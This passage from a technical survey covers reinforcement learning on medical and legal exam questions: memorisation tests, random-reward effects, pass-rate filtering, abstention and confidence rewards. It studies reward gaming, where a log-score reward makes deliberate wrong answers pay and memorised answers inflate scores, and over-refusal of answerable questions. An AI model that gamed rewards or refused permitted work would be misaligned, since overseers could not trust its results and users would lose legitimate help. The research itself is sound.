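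The better fix is to use the claim form and the employer's response, which the parties file before the hearing, but researchers rarely get access to them. Watson and colleagues cite earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights in which models performed worse when they used documents from before the judgment. Part of that drop may have come from missing information rather than from removing leaks.

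### Testing whether a model remembers a question

Exam questions circulate online with their answers, and a model may have learned them before the builder's own training begins. Five tests look for this:

| Test | Sign of memorization | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | A long string appears in both the training data and the test | Rewordings, translations, and training text that the builder can't search |
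| Truncated question | The model completes the question word for word | Answers remembered without the wording |
| Paraphrase | Accuracy falls when the wording changes | Memory of the case itself |
| Changed clinical detail | The model keeps the old answer after a change that makes it wrong | Memory in a model that notices the change |
| New questions | Accuracy is lower on questions written after the model's training cutoff | Old cases reused in new questions |

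Chen and colleagues removed training questions from their converted medical exams if they shared 64 consecutive characters with a test question. Taken literally, this rule can match unrelated questions, because a stock line such as "Which of the following is the most appropriate next step in management?" has 71 characters. The rule also misses disguised copies. *Context Training with Active Information Seeking* (2026) rates leaks from 0 to 5 and gives a 4 to an identical case with new demographics, such as a 45-year-old man who becomes 50. Finding no overlap between two datasets also doesn't show whether the base model was trained on the test questions earlier.

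The truncation test can detect memorization from that earlier training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama-3.1-8B's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set, LiveMathBench, Qwen completed none. It also completed only 0.37% of MinervaMath, an older set, so a benchmark's age alone doesn't show that a model has memorized it. With medical questions, the removed part has to include clinical facts, since a model could guess a stock closing line.

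In the case of the pregnant woman with a urinary infection, changing her age from 23 to 27 shouldn't affect the answer, but adding a fever and pain in her side should. Those symptoms suggest a kidney infection, for which nitrofurantoin is unsuitable. A model that still picks nitrofurantoin may have memorized the original question, or it may have failed to account for the fever. Comparing its error rate on altered old questions with its error rate on similar new ones helps distinguish these explanations.

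New questions give the cleanest test, but only until models are trained on them. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) excluded case reports from before July 2024, leaving 3,817. That suited the models of early 2025, but later models may have been trained on those reports. *DiagnosisArena* (2025) instead compares accuracy across publication years. It reports no clear sign of leakage overall, though Baichuan-M1 did slightly worse on cases from 2024. This is weak evidence either way, because cases from different years can differ in difficulty.

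### When random rewards seem to work

Memorized questions affect both training and testing. In training, a recalled answer earns the same reward as a reasoned one. Memorization does the most harm when the model recalls the answer in only some of its rollouts, because the update then favors those rollouts regardless of their reasoning.

Memorization can make a useless training method look effective. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 60% of the questions on a test but writes half of those answers in a format the scoring program can't read, so it scores 30%. Training that teaches only the right format would raise its score to 60% without improving its reasoning.

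Something similar may explain a puzzling result from 2025. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, a newer competition.

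Wu, Zhang and colleagues blame contamination, meaning that test questions had entered Qwen's earlier training. They reproduced the gains and found that much of the apparent improvement came from the prompt format. Before reinforcement learning, the model did far better without its official chat template, and training mostly brought its performance with the template up to that level. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model. The comparison with competition problems isn't exact, because the arithmetic reward gave partial credit for close answers and long calculations require different skills.

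Their explanation of how random rewards could strengthen memory depends on the limit on how far an update can change a token's probability. Within the limit, random pushes up and down cancel out on average. Beyond it, the algorithm blocks pushes that would move the probability further away but still allows pushes back. With a limit of 20%, the algorithm pushes a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 back up from below 0.4 and back down from above 0.6. It pushes a token that starts at 0.85 back up from below 0.68 but never back down, because the upper limit is 1.02 and no probability can exceed 1. On balance, this favors tokens that are already very likely, such as those in a memorized answer.

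Others dispute this account. Shao and colleagues argue that the same limit amplifies Qwen's habit of reasoning in a code-like style. Gupta and Joshi also describe work that finds the limit's effect too small to matter and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the limit mainly changes how varied the model's output is. The paper also says that its training questions don't appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but the model could still have memorized test questions.

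*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers the best evidence that random rewards can improve a model without memorized training questions. It describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, which contain no question to remember. The results differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. An instruction can apparently bring out useful habits that random updates then reinforce. Contamination probably explains part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but not every gain from random rewards.

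All these experiments used mathematics, and it's uncertain whether their results apply to medical and legal exams. Guo and colleagues used Qwen2 instead of Qwen2.5 for their work on distractors because of concerns about contamination. Zhang and colleagues, who tracked the six stages of training on MedQA, used Qwen2.5. The evidence against Qwen2.5 concerns mathematics benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the model had memorized MedQA. In law, Ovcharov probed models for memorization of the Ukrainian judges' exam and found no sign of it.

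A builder can check a medical or legal training run by training two copies of the model on the same questions, one with correct rewards and one with random rewards. Both copies then take the old exam and answer new questions that experts wrote after the base model's training cutoff. If the random-reward copy improves almost as much as the other copy on the old exam, the correct rewards explain little of the improvement. If the correct-reward copy improves on the old exam but not on the new questions, memorization is a likely explanation.

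## Filtering the question pool and its effect on the model

Even after the builder has checked for wrong keys and leaks, many of the remaining questions aren't worth training on. The usual filters work best in this order:

1. Drop questions whose answers the verifier can't score.
2. Drop ambiguous questions and those that lack a necessary fact.
3. Drop questions that the model always solves.
4. Drop questions that the model never solves.

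The first two filters need at most a few model calls per question, while the last two need a set of rollouts. Running eight rollouts for each of MedQA's training questions produces more than 81,000 responses. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) notes that sampling can often stop early, since one success proves that the model doesn't always fail.

Besides reducing cost, this order lets an earlier filter remove questions with two defensible answers before they can pass for questions of ideal difficulty. Suppose a model prescribes nitrofurantoin for the pregnant woman's urinary infection in half of its rollouts and cephalexin in the other half. Both answers are defensible, but the key accepts only nitrofurantoin, so the pass rate is 50%, which the last two filters treat as ideal.

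### How many groups are useful

Groups whose rollouts all pass or all fail add nothing to the update, so the useful share of groups at a pass rate of $p$ is $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the number of rollouts per group.

| Pass rate | Useful groups with 8 rollouts | Useful groups with 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 25% or 75% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% |
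| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% |

A total of 1,000 rollouts can be divided into 125 groups of eight. A group is useful for training if it contains both a success and a failure, which is true of about 124 groups at a pass rate of 50% but only 42 at 5%. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that 50% also maximizes the number of success-failure pairs within a group. Some builders aim for that pass rate when choosing questions. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) describes ranking science questions by their distance from intermediate success and keeping the nearest 2,000 for each subtask.

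The exact target pass rate probably matters less than avoiding the extremes, since at least 90% of groups are useful at any pass rate between 25% and 75%. *QUBRIC* (2026), which scores open answers with rubrics, compared training on questions from three pass-rate bands. On the legal benchmark PLawBench, its model scored 37.1 before training, 41.7 after training on the 10–30% band, 41.3 on the 20–50% band and 42.9 on the 40–60% band. On creative writing, the bands differed by up to 4.4 points, but the hardest band had less than half as many questions as the others.

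### Sorting the questions that a model never solves

A pass rate of zero may mean that a question is too hard. It may also come from a fault in the key, the question or the verifier:

| Cause | Example | Evidence for this cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too hard for this model | A valid case that a stronger model solves | The stronger model's answer matches the key | Save it for later, or add help |
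| Wrong or outdated key | A morphine equivalent for methadone based on the old factor of 12 | Strong models agree on a different answer | Ask an expert |
| Missing information | The breast cancer case that never mentions the cells that identify the tumor | Strong models disagree or answer "unknown" | Restore the fact, or relabel the question as unanswerable |
| Verifier failure | "Giant cell arteritis" rejected because the key has "temporal arteritis" | A stronger judge accepts the rejected answers | Repair the verifier |

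A builder can start with the cheapest checks:

1. Show the rejected answers to a stronger judge, and look for responses that ran out of space or broke the required layout.
2. Sample more rollouts. A question with a true pass rate of 5% fails all eight rollouts 66% of the time, but it fails all 64 only 4% of the time.
3. Put the remaining questions through the same audit as a suspect answer key, with strong models answering first and experts reviewing the disagreements. Experts should also check some questions on which the models match the key, because a model that remembers the source article can do so even when the question is unsolvable.

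The meaning of a zero pass rate depends on the question's format. Random guessing rarely fails a four-option question eight times in a row, so a zero on such a question usually means that the model consistently picks an option the answer key marks wrong, because either the model has a misconception or the key is wrong.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a quicker method in which two models each attempt every question 16 times. It drops a question if the weaker model solves it at least 15 times or the stronger one never does. The second rule is meant to catch faulty questions but, like Ma and colleagues' cutoff, it also removes valid ones that are too hard for the stronger model. *QuestA* (2025) instead adds material to hard questions so that the model finds correct solutions more often. For the arteritis case, the added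 material could be a sentence explaining that jaw pain on chewing suggests poor blood flow.

Small samples also make the labels unreliable. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sorted 1,023 mathematics problems by whether a small model solved them at most 10% of the time. They measured agreement between two sets of hard problems as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. With 8 to 16 rollouts per problem, agreement was only 0.63 to 0.73, and they estimate that reaching 0.90 would take 242 rollouts. They also removed 218 problems because at least one training run had never rewarded them. The model later solved 116 of these at least once in 128 attempts.

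Most of the disagreement involved problems close to the 10% threshold, where a wrong label does little harm to training. A useful filter therefore doesn't need 242 rollouts per question, but eight failures don't prove that a question is impossible.

### Measuring difficulty again during training

Pass rates measured before training soon become outdated. A question that starts at 40% may reach 95% halfway through training, leaving only a third of its groups useful. Other questions become useful later. Chakma and colleagues followed 156 problems that earlier research had called unlearnable. In every run, the average pass rate on these problems rose by 12 to 13 points within 120 steps. A builder who permanently removed them at the start would have missed this improvement.

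*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes filtering questions both before and during training, and reports that filtering during training added substantial benefits beyond those of the first filter. During training, *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* filters the unused questions again with newer versions of the model. *RLPR* (2025), which uses rewards that aren't simply 0 or 1, removes questions whose rewards vary too little and adjusts the cutoff as the average variation changes.

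Training rollouts can also be used to measure each question's success rate without extra rollouts. Du and colleagues tracked this rate, $s$, while training Kimi k1.5 and sampled questions in proportion to $1-s$. This focuses training on the questions the model fails most often, but it gives the highest priority to questions with no successes, including any that the model never gets right because the answer key is wrong. Anyone using this rule should set a question aside for checking after it has been sampled several times without a success.

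### AlphaMed and the difficulty of medical questions

In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the medical model AlphaMed on questions that a strict filter would have removed. They used GRPO on public multiple-choice questions, rewarded only the correct letter, and gave the model no worked reasoning to imitate.

To measure difficulty, they had Llama-3.1-8B answer each available training question five times. They then sorted the questions into six levels, from L1 (all five answers right) to L6 (none right).

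| Source | Questions | All five right (L1) | Mixed (L2–L5) | None right (L6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 10,178 | 19% | 37% | 43% |
| MedMCQA | 182,822 | 35% | 33% | 32% |
| PubMedQA | 211,268 | 46% | 38% | 16% |

The 43% for MedQA looks too high. The counts imply an average pass rate of 41% on its training questions, but the paper reports 58.7% for the same model on its test questions. For MedMCQA, the two figures are 54% and 56%. Some of MedQA's zeros may therefore be due to something other than difficulty, such as answers the scoring program couldn't read.

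The team first compared the three sources, using 200 questions from each level. Training on MedQA gave an average accuracy of 58.96% over six benchmarks, compared with 57.41% for MedMCQA and 55.71% for PubMedQA. Doubling the number of questions raised the MedQA and MedMCQA averages by about a percentage point and left the PubMedQA average almost unchanged. A program generated PubMedQA's yes-or-no training questions from abstracts. The reward on these questions leveled off after about 20 steps, and the share of useful groups fell quickly.

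Liu and colleagues conclude that the sources differ in how informative their questions are, and suggest question length as a rough measure of this. The order of the three sources fits that explanation, but differences in the number of answer options or in how carefully the questions were written could also explain it.

They then added progressively harder questions to the training set. Scores on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA peaked at moderate difficulty and fell when they added L5 and L6, while scores on MedXpert, the hardest benchmark, kept rising. Training only on L5 and L6 gave the best MedXpert score but worse results on the other benchmarks.

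Easy questions were surprisingly useful. Training on L1 alone was enough to beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, the model from Chen and colleagues' conversion project, on MedXpert. One reason may be that the model can still get a question wrong after answering it correctly five times out of five. If the pass rate is 90%, the model gets all five answers right 59% of the time, and 57% of groups of eight answers are useful because they contain both right and wrong answers. Easy questions may also teach the model to finish its reasoning with a readable answer.

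For the final models, the team used all of MedQA and 1,600 MedMCQA questions from each level, and left out PubMedQA. The paper gives a total of 19,178 questions, but these parts add up to 19,778. Training lasted 300 steps of 64 questions each, about one pass through the data.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | AlphaMed 8B | Llama-3.1-70B | AlphaMed 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
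| MedMCQA | 56.2 | 60.4 | 64.5 | 72.5 | 75.1 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 | 79.2 | 80.4 | 78.5 | 80.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 58.7 | 63.7 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 79.6 |
| GPQA, medical | 42.7 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 55.7 | 77.5 |
| MedXpert | 13.0 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 21.3 | 32.6 |

These gains show that training can work well without removing the easiest and hardest questions. Filtering could still help, but the paper has no full-size run on a filtered version of the same data to test this.

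All six benchmarks offer a fixed set of answers, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter AlphaMed based on Qwen2.5 on short-answer versions of medical exams. It scored 9.5%, compared with 43.2% for the model it started from. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its score to 24.5%. But when the researchers ran their own training of the same starting model on AlphaMed's questions, also as multiple-choice questions, it scored 46.3% on short answers. Training on multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't have to cause such a loss, though it's unclear from this comparison which difference between the two training runs prevented it.

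### Questions that can be guessed

Pass rates don't show whether a model reasoned its way to an answer, so Du and colleagues dropped questions from the Kimi k1.5 question pool if a model could guess the answer within eight tries without reasoning. They report that allowing eight tries removed most of the questions that were easy to exploit.

The rule is strict. If a single guess has a 5% chance of being right, the rule removes the question 34% of the time.

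In medicine, the test can't distinguish guessing from knowledge. A well-trained model can recall, without reasoning, that G6PD deficiency is a reason to avoid nitrofurantoin. Filtering out such questions does little harm if the aim is to train reasoning.

Losing ordinary diagnoses could be worse. A model that always names the most common cause of a complaint will often be right, so the filter would remove many typical cases and keep unusual ones. Training on what remains could teach the model to overlook the obvious diagnosis. This effect is plausible, but the Kimi k1.5 report doesn't test for it. A builder could guard against it by comparing the mix of diagnoses before and after filtering, and by measuring accuracy both with and without reasoning. If reasoning raises a question's pass rate from 30% to 80%, training on it still rewards reasoning, even though a model can sometimes guess the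 answer.

### What the remaining questions have in common

Together, the filters favor questions with a short, settled answer that the model can reach from the facts given. The verifier's limits exclude most treatment plans and advice. The check for ambiguity excludes cases where specialists disagree and legal questions that no court has settled. The check for missing information excludes cases where the best reply is to ask for more.

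A filter would reject the exam question about the pregnant woman as incomplete if it didn't rule out a fever and kidney tenderness, even though that version would be closer to a real consultation. If every training question is complete, a rollout that asks for information instead of answering gets no reward. *TruthRL* (2025) makes the related point that "I don't know" counts as an error when the reward has only two values, correct and incorrect.

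Such training might therefore make a model answer unanswerable questions, commit to a diagnosis too early or ask fewer questions. The evidence is strongest for the first effect, but it comes from mathematics.

### Measured effects on unanswerable questions

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After training on only answerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models also refused less often.

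In a second run, the team replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, made by deleting a key fact or introducing a contradiction. The reward for these was 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for any other answer. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after each run:

| Test | All training problems answerable | 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
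| Accuracy, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 72% | 72% |
| Accuracy, AMC23 (competition problems) | 57% | 50% |

This is good evidence that the mix of questions changes whether a model admits that it can't answer. The 99% is harder to interpret because the factual test had no answerable questions, so a model that refused nearly every factual question would score just as well. The amount needed also varied. A 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 30%, and 10% had little effect on it. Shi and colleagues note that the benefit still needs testing in legal and clinical work.

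*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) found a larger downside to training on unanswerable questions. Its 3-billion-parameter model refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions on a test that includes some medical cases, but it also wrongly refused 20.4% of answerable questions, and its accuracy on those was 57.2%. A version trained without unanswerable questions refused only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions and 0.5% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on answerable questions was 67.5%. The paper doesn't make clear whether this version also lacked unanswerable examples in the supervised training that came first, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

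### Early answers in clinical tests

Fully trained models often answer medical questions too soon. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on MedQA questions with the correct option removed. The models could decline to answer but still chose an option 55% to 81% of the time. As with the altered Polish exams, some of those choices may have been defensible.

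The models also answered open questions from patients and clinicians. When a question lacked important context but contained no sign of danger, they answered too soon 73% to 96% of the time. For urgent questions that lacked context, they did so 5% to 36% of the time. A prompt that encouraged caution reduced early answers but didn't eliminate them.

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), a model could request information one item at a time. It immediately diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any laboratory tests, and missed the patient's acute leukemia. Such models sometimes fail even though they have the necessary knowledge. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) examined cases in which models had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early. Given enough evidence, the models ranked the right diagnosis first in 49%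 to 78% of those cases.

These studies don't show that question filters, or even reinforcement learning, caused the behavior. The models went through many kinds of training, and none of the studies compares versions of a model that differ only in their training questions.

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, come closer to testing the cause. They trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, in simulations of prescription refills, emergency diagnosis and dosing. The model saw an incomplete case, could request findings one at a time, and then had to choose an action. When only the outcome earned a reward, training often raised the average reward but taught the model to choose an action early. For one simulated patient with dangerous abdominal pain, the best strategy was to collect four findings before emergency treatment, but the trained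 model stopped after one. Adding a reward for questions that reduced uncertainty improved the results in emergency diagnosis across three training runs.

The reward in the simulations penalized each question the model asked, so it favored short conversations. The emergency diagnosis test set had only two high-risk cases. Most importantly for filtering, Murphy and Saenz varied the reward, not the selection of training questions.

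Rewarding only outcomes doesn't always make a model ask fewer questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model learned to ask for clarification about equally often. One was rewarded only for outcomes, while the other also earned credit for questions that recovered the missing fact. Without that credit, the replies no longer helped the model answer. Counting a model's questions is therefore not enough to measure how well it seeks clarification.

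No controlled study seems to have varied the filter on clinical or legal questions and measured whether the trained model commits to an answer too early. AlphaMed and *QUBRIC* varied the difficulty of such questions but reported only benchmark scores.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on equally large pools of medical cases. One pool would contain only complete cases, and 10% of the cases in the other would lack a decisive fact. The incomplete cases can still have a checkable answer. For the pregnant woman, the model would have to ask about fever or pain in her side. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes making such training questions by removing information from MedMCQA, then rewarding the model for asking about what was removed.

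The builder could compare the two copies using an evaluation proposed in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) that pairs answerable cases with underspecified ones. The test should count both how often each copy answers an underspecified case and how often it asks an unnecessary question about an answerable one. If it counted only the first, a model that always asks for more information would get a perfect score.

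## Questions with more than one defensible answer

Filters usually remove ambiguous questions, which is sensible when the reward is either 1 or 0. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers who train its models on their own tasks, the company tells developers to check whether qualified experts agree. If experts who work independently, with the same information as the model, reach different answers, the task may need revision. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, it recommends tasks on which experts consistently agree but models struggle. (OpenAI has since closed the service to new users, but the advice applies to any training with a single reference answer.)

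Doctors and lawyers spend much of their time on questions with more than one defensible answer, and a model that never trains on them gets no practice in handling uncertainty. Training on these questions requires a different reward from the one used for questions with a single correct answer.

### Differential diagnosis

A differential diagnosis is a list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually with the most likely first. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. A doctor might suspect appendicitis or a kidney stone, and order a blood count and a urine test. The patient probably has only one of these diseases, but both tests are correct next steps.

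The likeliest disease doesn't settle what to do next, because some diseases are much more dangerous to miss. Suppose a disease has probability $p$, treating a patient who has it brings a benefit $B$, and treating one who doesn't does harm $H$. Treatment is worthwhile when $pB > (1-p)H$, which means

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

Untreated giant cell arteritis can cause blindness. If the benefit of preventing that is nine times the harm of unnecessary steroids, a doctor should start treatment whenever the probability of the disease is above 10%, even if an ordinary headache is far more likely. An answer key that stores only the most likely diagnosis can't be used to reward the decision to treat.

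Doctors also act on how certain a colleague's note sounds, since "possible pneumonia" may call for another test and "pneumonia" for treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested three language models on 1,200 clinical documents and found that the models preserved the original expressions of uncertainty at rates often below 50%.

Models also seem to be weaker at listing possible diagnoses than at naming the final one. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* reports results for 21 models on 29 cases. The models were most consistently weak at differential diagnosis and choosing tests, and generally scored higher on final diagnosis and management. Training on single diagnoses could produce this pattern, but so could differences in task difficulty.

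### Hard cases in law

Statutes use general terms such as "vehicle" or "reasonable care". Lawyers call these terms open-textured because no definition settles every future case. Courts may also have issued conflicting decisions on the same point.

Legal philosophers disagree about whether such cases have a right answer. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart argued that a general term has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of doubt". A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, toy cars or a tank used as a war memorial. Hart thought existing law doesn't determine the result in the penumbra, so the judge has to use discretion.

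Ronald Dworkin rejected this view, most fully in *Law's Empire* (1986). He held that the law includes the principles that best justify a community's legal practice, and that judges must look for the interpretation that best fits and justifies that practice. On his account, even hard cases generally have a right answer, although competent lawyers may never agree on what it is. In one of his examples, a New York case from 1889, a man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the will. The statute on wills didn't exclude murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong.

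Neither Hart's view nor Dworkin's gives the builder an answer that a program can check. If Hart is right, the answer key to a penumbral question, one the wording of the law doesn't settle, records one judge's choice. Dworkin holds that a correct answer exists, but the key would still record only someone's argument about what it is. The disagreement also affects what a model's stated confidence means. On Dworkin's view, "60% sure" can be the chance that an interpretation is right. Hart's view leaves nothing to be right about before the court decides, so the figure can only be a forecast of the court's decision.

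### Law as a program

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes turning legal rules into code to get a checkable reward. A language model translates a statute into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for law, and a separate program checks the translation. Catala represents a statute as a general rule with exceptions. If two exceptions apply at once, Catala reports a conflict instead of choosing between them, which is a useful way to mark an ambiguity.

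The proposed reward has three levels. A translation gets full credit if it has no type errors (such as adding a date to a sum of money) and passes a set of tests based on legal commentary and worked examples. It gets partial credit if it has no type errors but fails the tests, and no credit if it has type errors.

The clearest example is the German rule for calculating deadlines. If a letter arrives on 10 March and starts a one-month period, the day of arrival doesn't count and the period ends on 10 April. If that is a Saturday, the deadline moves to the next working day. Once the code states these rules correctly, the checker can guarantee that the calculation follows from them.

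For open-textured rules, the checker can verify only the structure of the argument. The US Congress may regulate activities that substantially affect commerce between states, and courts consider five factors, including whether the activity is economic. The language model decides whether each factor supports the regulation and gives its reasons. The checker confirms that the analysis covers all five factors in the right order, but it can't verify whether the activity is economic. Heydari and Leowald argue that precedent gradually shrinks this unchecked part. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Raich* (2005), for instance, lower courts have had to treat growing marijuana for personal medical use as economic.

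They also argue that a model can't game this reward, because a sound checker never certifies an invalid result. This claim is too strong because, as they acknowledge, a valid program can still encode the wrong rule. In the deadline example, the checker proves that the deadline doesn't fall before the triggering event or the unadjusted deadline. A program that ended every period a day early could pass both checks, so catching it would depend on the worked examples.

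The required structure can itself be disputed. In the commerce example, the code treats a finding that the activity isn't economic as fatal, whatever the other factors show. But in *Morrison* (2000), one of the cases Heydari and Leowald cite, the Supreme Court declined to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of noneconomic activity. The reward could therefore penalize a defensible argument. Heydari and Leowald have not yet benchmarked the design, which looks most promising for deadlines, taxes and eligibility rules.

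### How a binary reward treats doubt

Suppose 60% of patients with a certain set of findings have appendicitis and 40% have a kidney stone. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model that always answers "appendicitis" averages 0.60. A model that gives each answer as often as it is true averages 0.52 ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), so training pushes toward always naming the more likely diagnosis.

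A rollout that answers "appendicitis" and adds that a stone is nearly as likely gets the same reward as one that answers "appendicitis" with certainty. "I don't know" gets no reward, just like a wrong answer. The alternatives below change one or more of these rewards.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence $q$, between 0 and 1, along with its answer. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

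$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have long used. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward works out to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

An answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60% confidence, and 0.20 if it states 100%. Stating the true probability always earns the most on average. The most likely answer is also the best choice, since "kidney stone", with a 40% chance, earns only 0.16 when the model states 40%.

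The logarithmic score lacks this second property. Under it, the model loses $-\ln q$ when it is right and $-\ln(1-q)$ when it is wrong. If this replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn about −0.07 on average, even if the model reported that 60% honestly. An absurd answer at 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would score higher by being wrong on purpose.

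The Brier term also changes which groups of rollouts are useful for training. When all eight rollouts are wrong, a binary reward gives no update, but the Brier term penalizes the least confident rollout least, which gives it a positive advantage. The model can therefore learn to report low confidence on questions it never solves.

On any single question, however, the reward is highest for certainty in the right answer. If the stored diagnosis is appendicitis, a rollout that assigns it 100% probability scores 1.00 and one that assigns it 60% scores 0.84. The model learns to say 60% only if some similar patients in the training set have a different diagnosis. A filter that keeps only textbook cases removes those patients, and a model that memorizes individual cases can be certain about each one without losing reward.

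Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The Brier term reduced this error from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary training.

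The benefit partly carried over to six other datasets, where the calibration error was 0.21 with the Brier term and 0.46 without it. The untrained model's error was 0.40, so training without the Brier term had made calibration worse. But a separate classifier, trained to predict whether the model trained without the Brier term was right, achieved 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets. Much of the improvement is therefore available without changing the reward, though it requires running a second model.

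Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, tested a confidence reward on hospital records of 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal diseases. Their system names the most likely disease, gives a confidence level, then orders a test or makes a diagnosis. They scored its confidence with a clipped logarithmic rule but trained the choice of disease separately with supervised learning, which should discourage deliberate mistakes. Calibration error fell from 0.069 to 0.037, and the accuracy of working diagnoses rose from 75.7% to 81.9%. The supervised learning probably explains much of the gain in accuracy.

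They also charged the model for each test it ordered. Average spending fell from $1,428 to $1,296 per patient, and accuracy averaged over the four diseases fell from 82.3% to 81.3%. A similar model that received every available result scored 92.8%, with tests costing $3,793. The setting is much easier than an emergency department, because the model knows the patient has one of four diseases.

### Rewarding a list of answers

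Puri and colleagues extend the Brier reward to a list. The model gives $K$ different answers, each with a confidence $q_i$. If $c_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ belongs to the set of reference answers and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-c_i)^2$$

One study trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, a collection of simulated patients with a list of plausible diagnoses for each. For comparison, it also trained models to give a single answer and sampled three responses from each model.

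| Training | Correct diagnoses per set of three | First or single answer correct | Calibration error of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 0.62 | 50% | 0.34 |
| One answer, with Brier term | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| Three answers, correctness only | 0.79 | 42% | 0.16 |
| Three answers, with Brier term | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |

For single answers, the Brier term greatly improved calibration without lowering accuracy. Models trained on lists found more of the reference diagnoses, and a list took just over half as many tokens as three separate responses. But the first answer in a list was 8 to 12 points less accurate than a single answer. The list format seems to cause much of this loss, because the first model in the table also fell from 50% to 42% when the researchers asked it for three diagnoses without training it on lists. Those lists averaged 0.67 correct diagnoses,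 and training on lists added 0.12.

The confidences in this experiment estimate the chance that a diagnosis appears in the reference list, not the chance that the patient has the disease. In one printed response, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%, leaving nothing for any other disease. Making confidences add up to 100% hurt calibration on HotpotQA, where the right answer was often missing from the model's list of answers.

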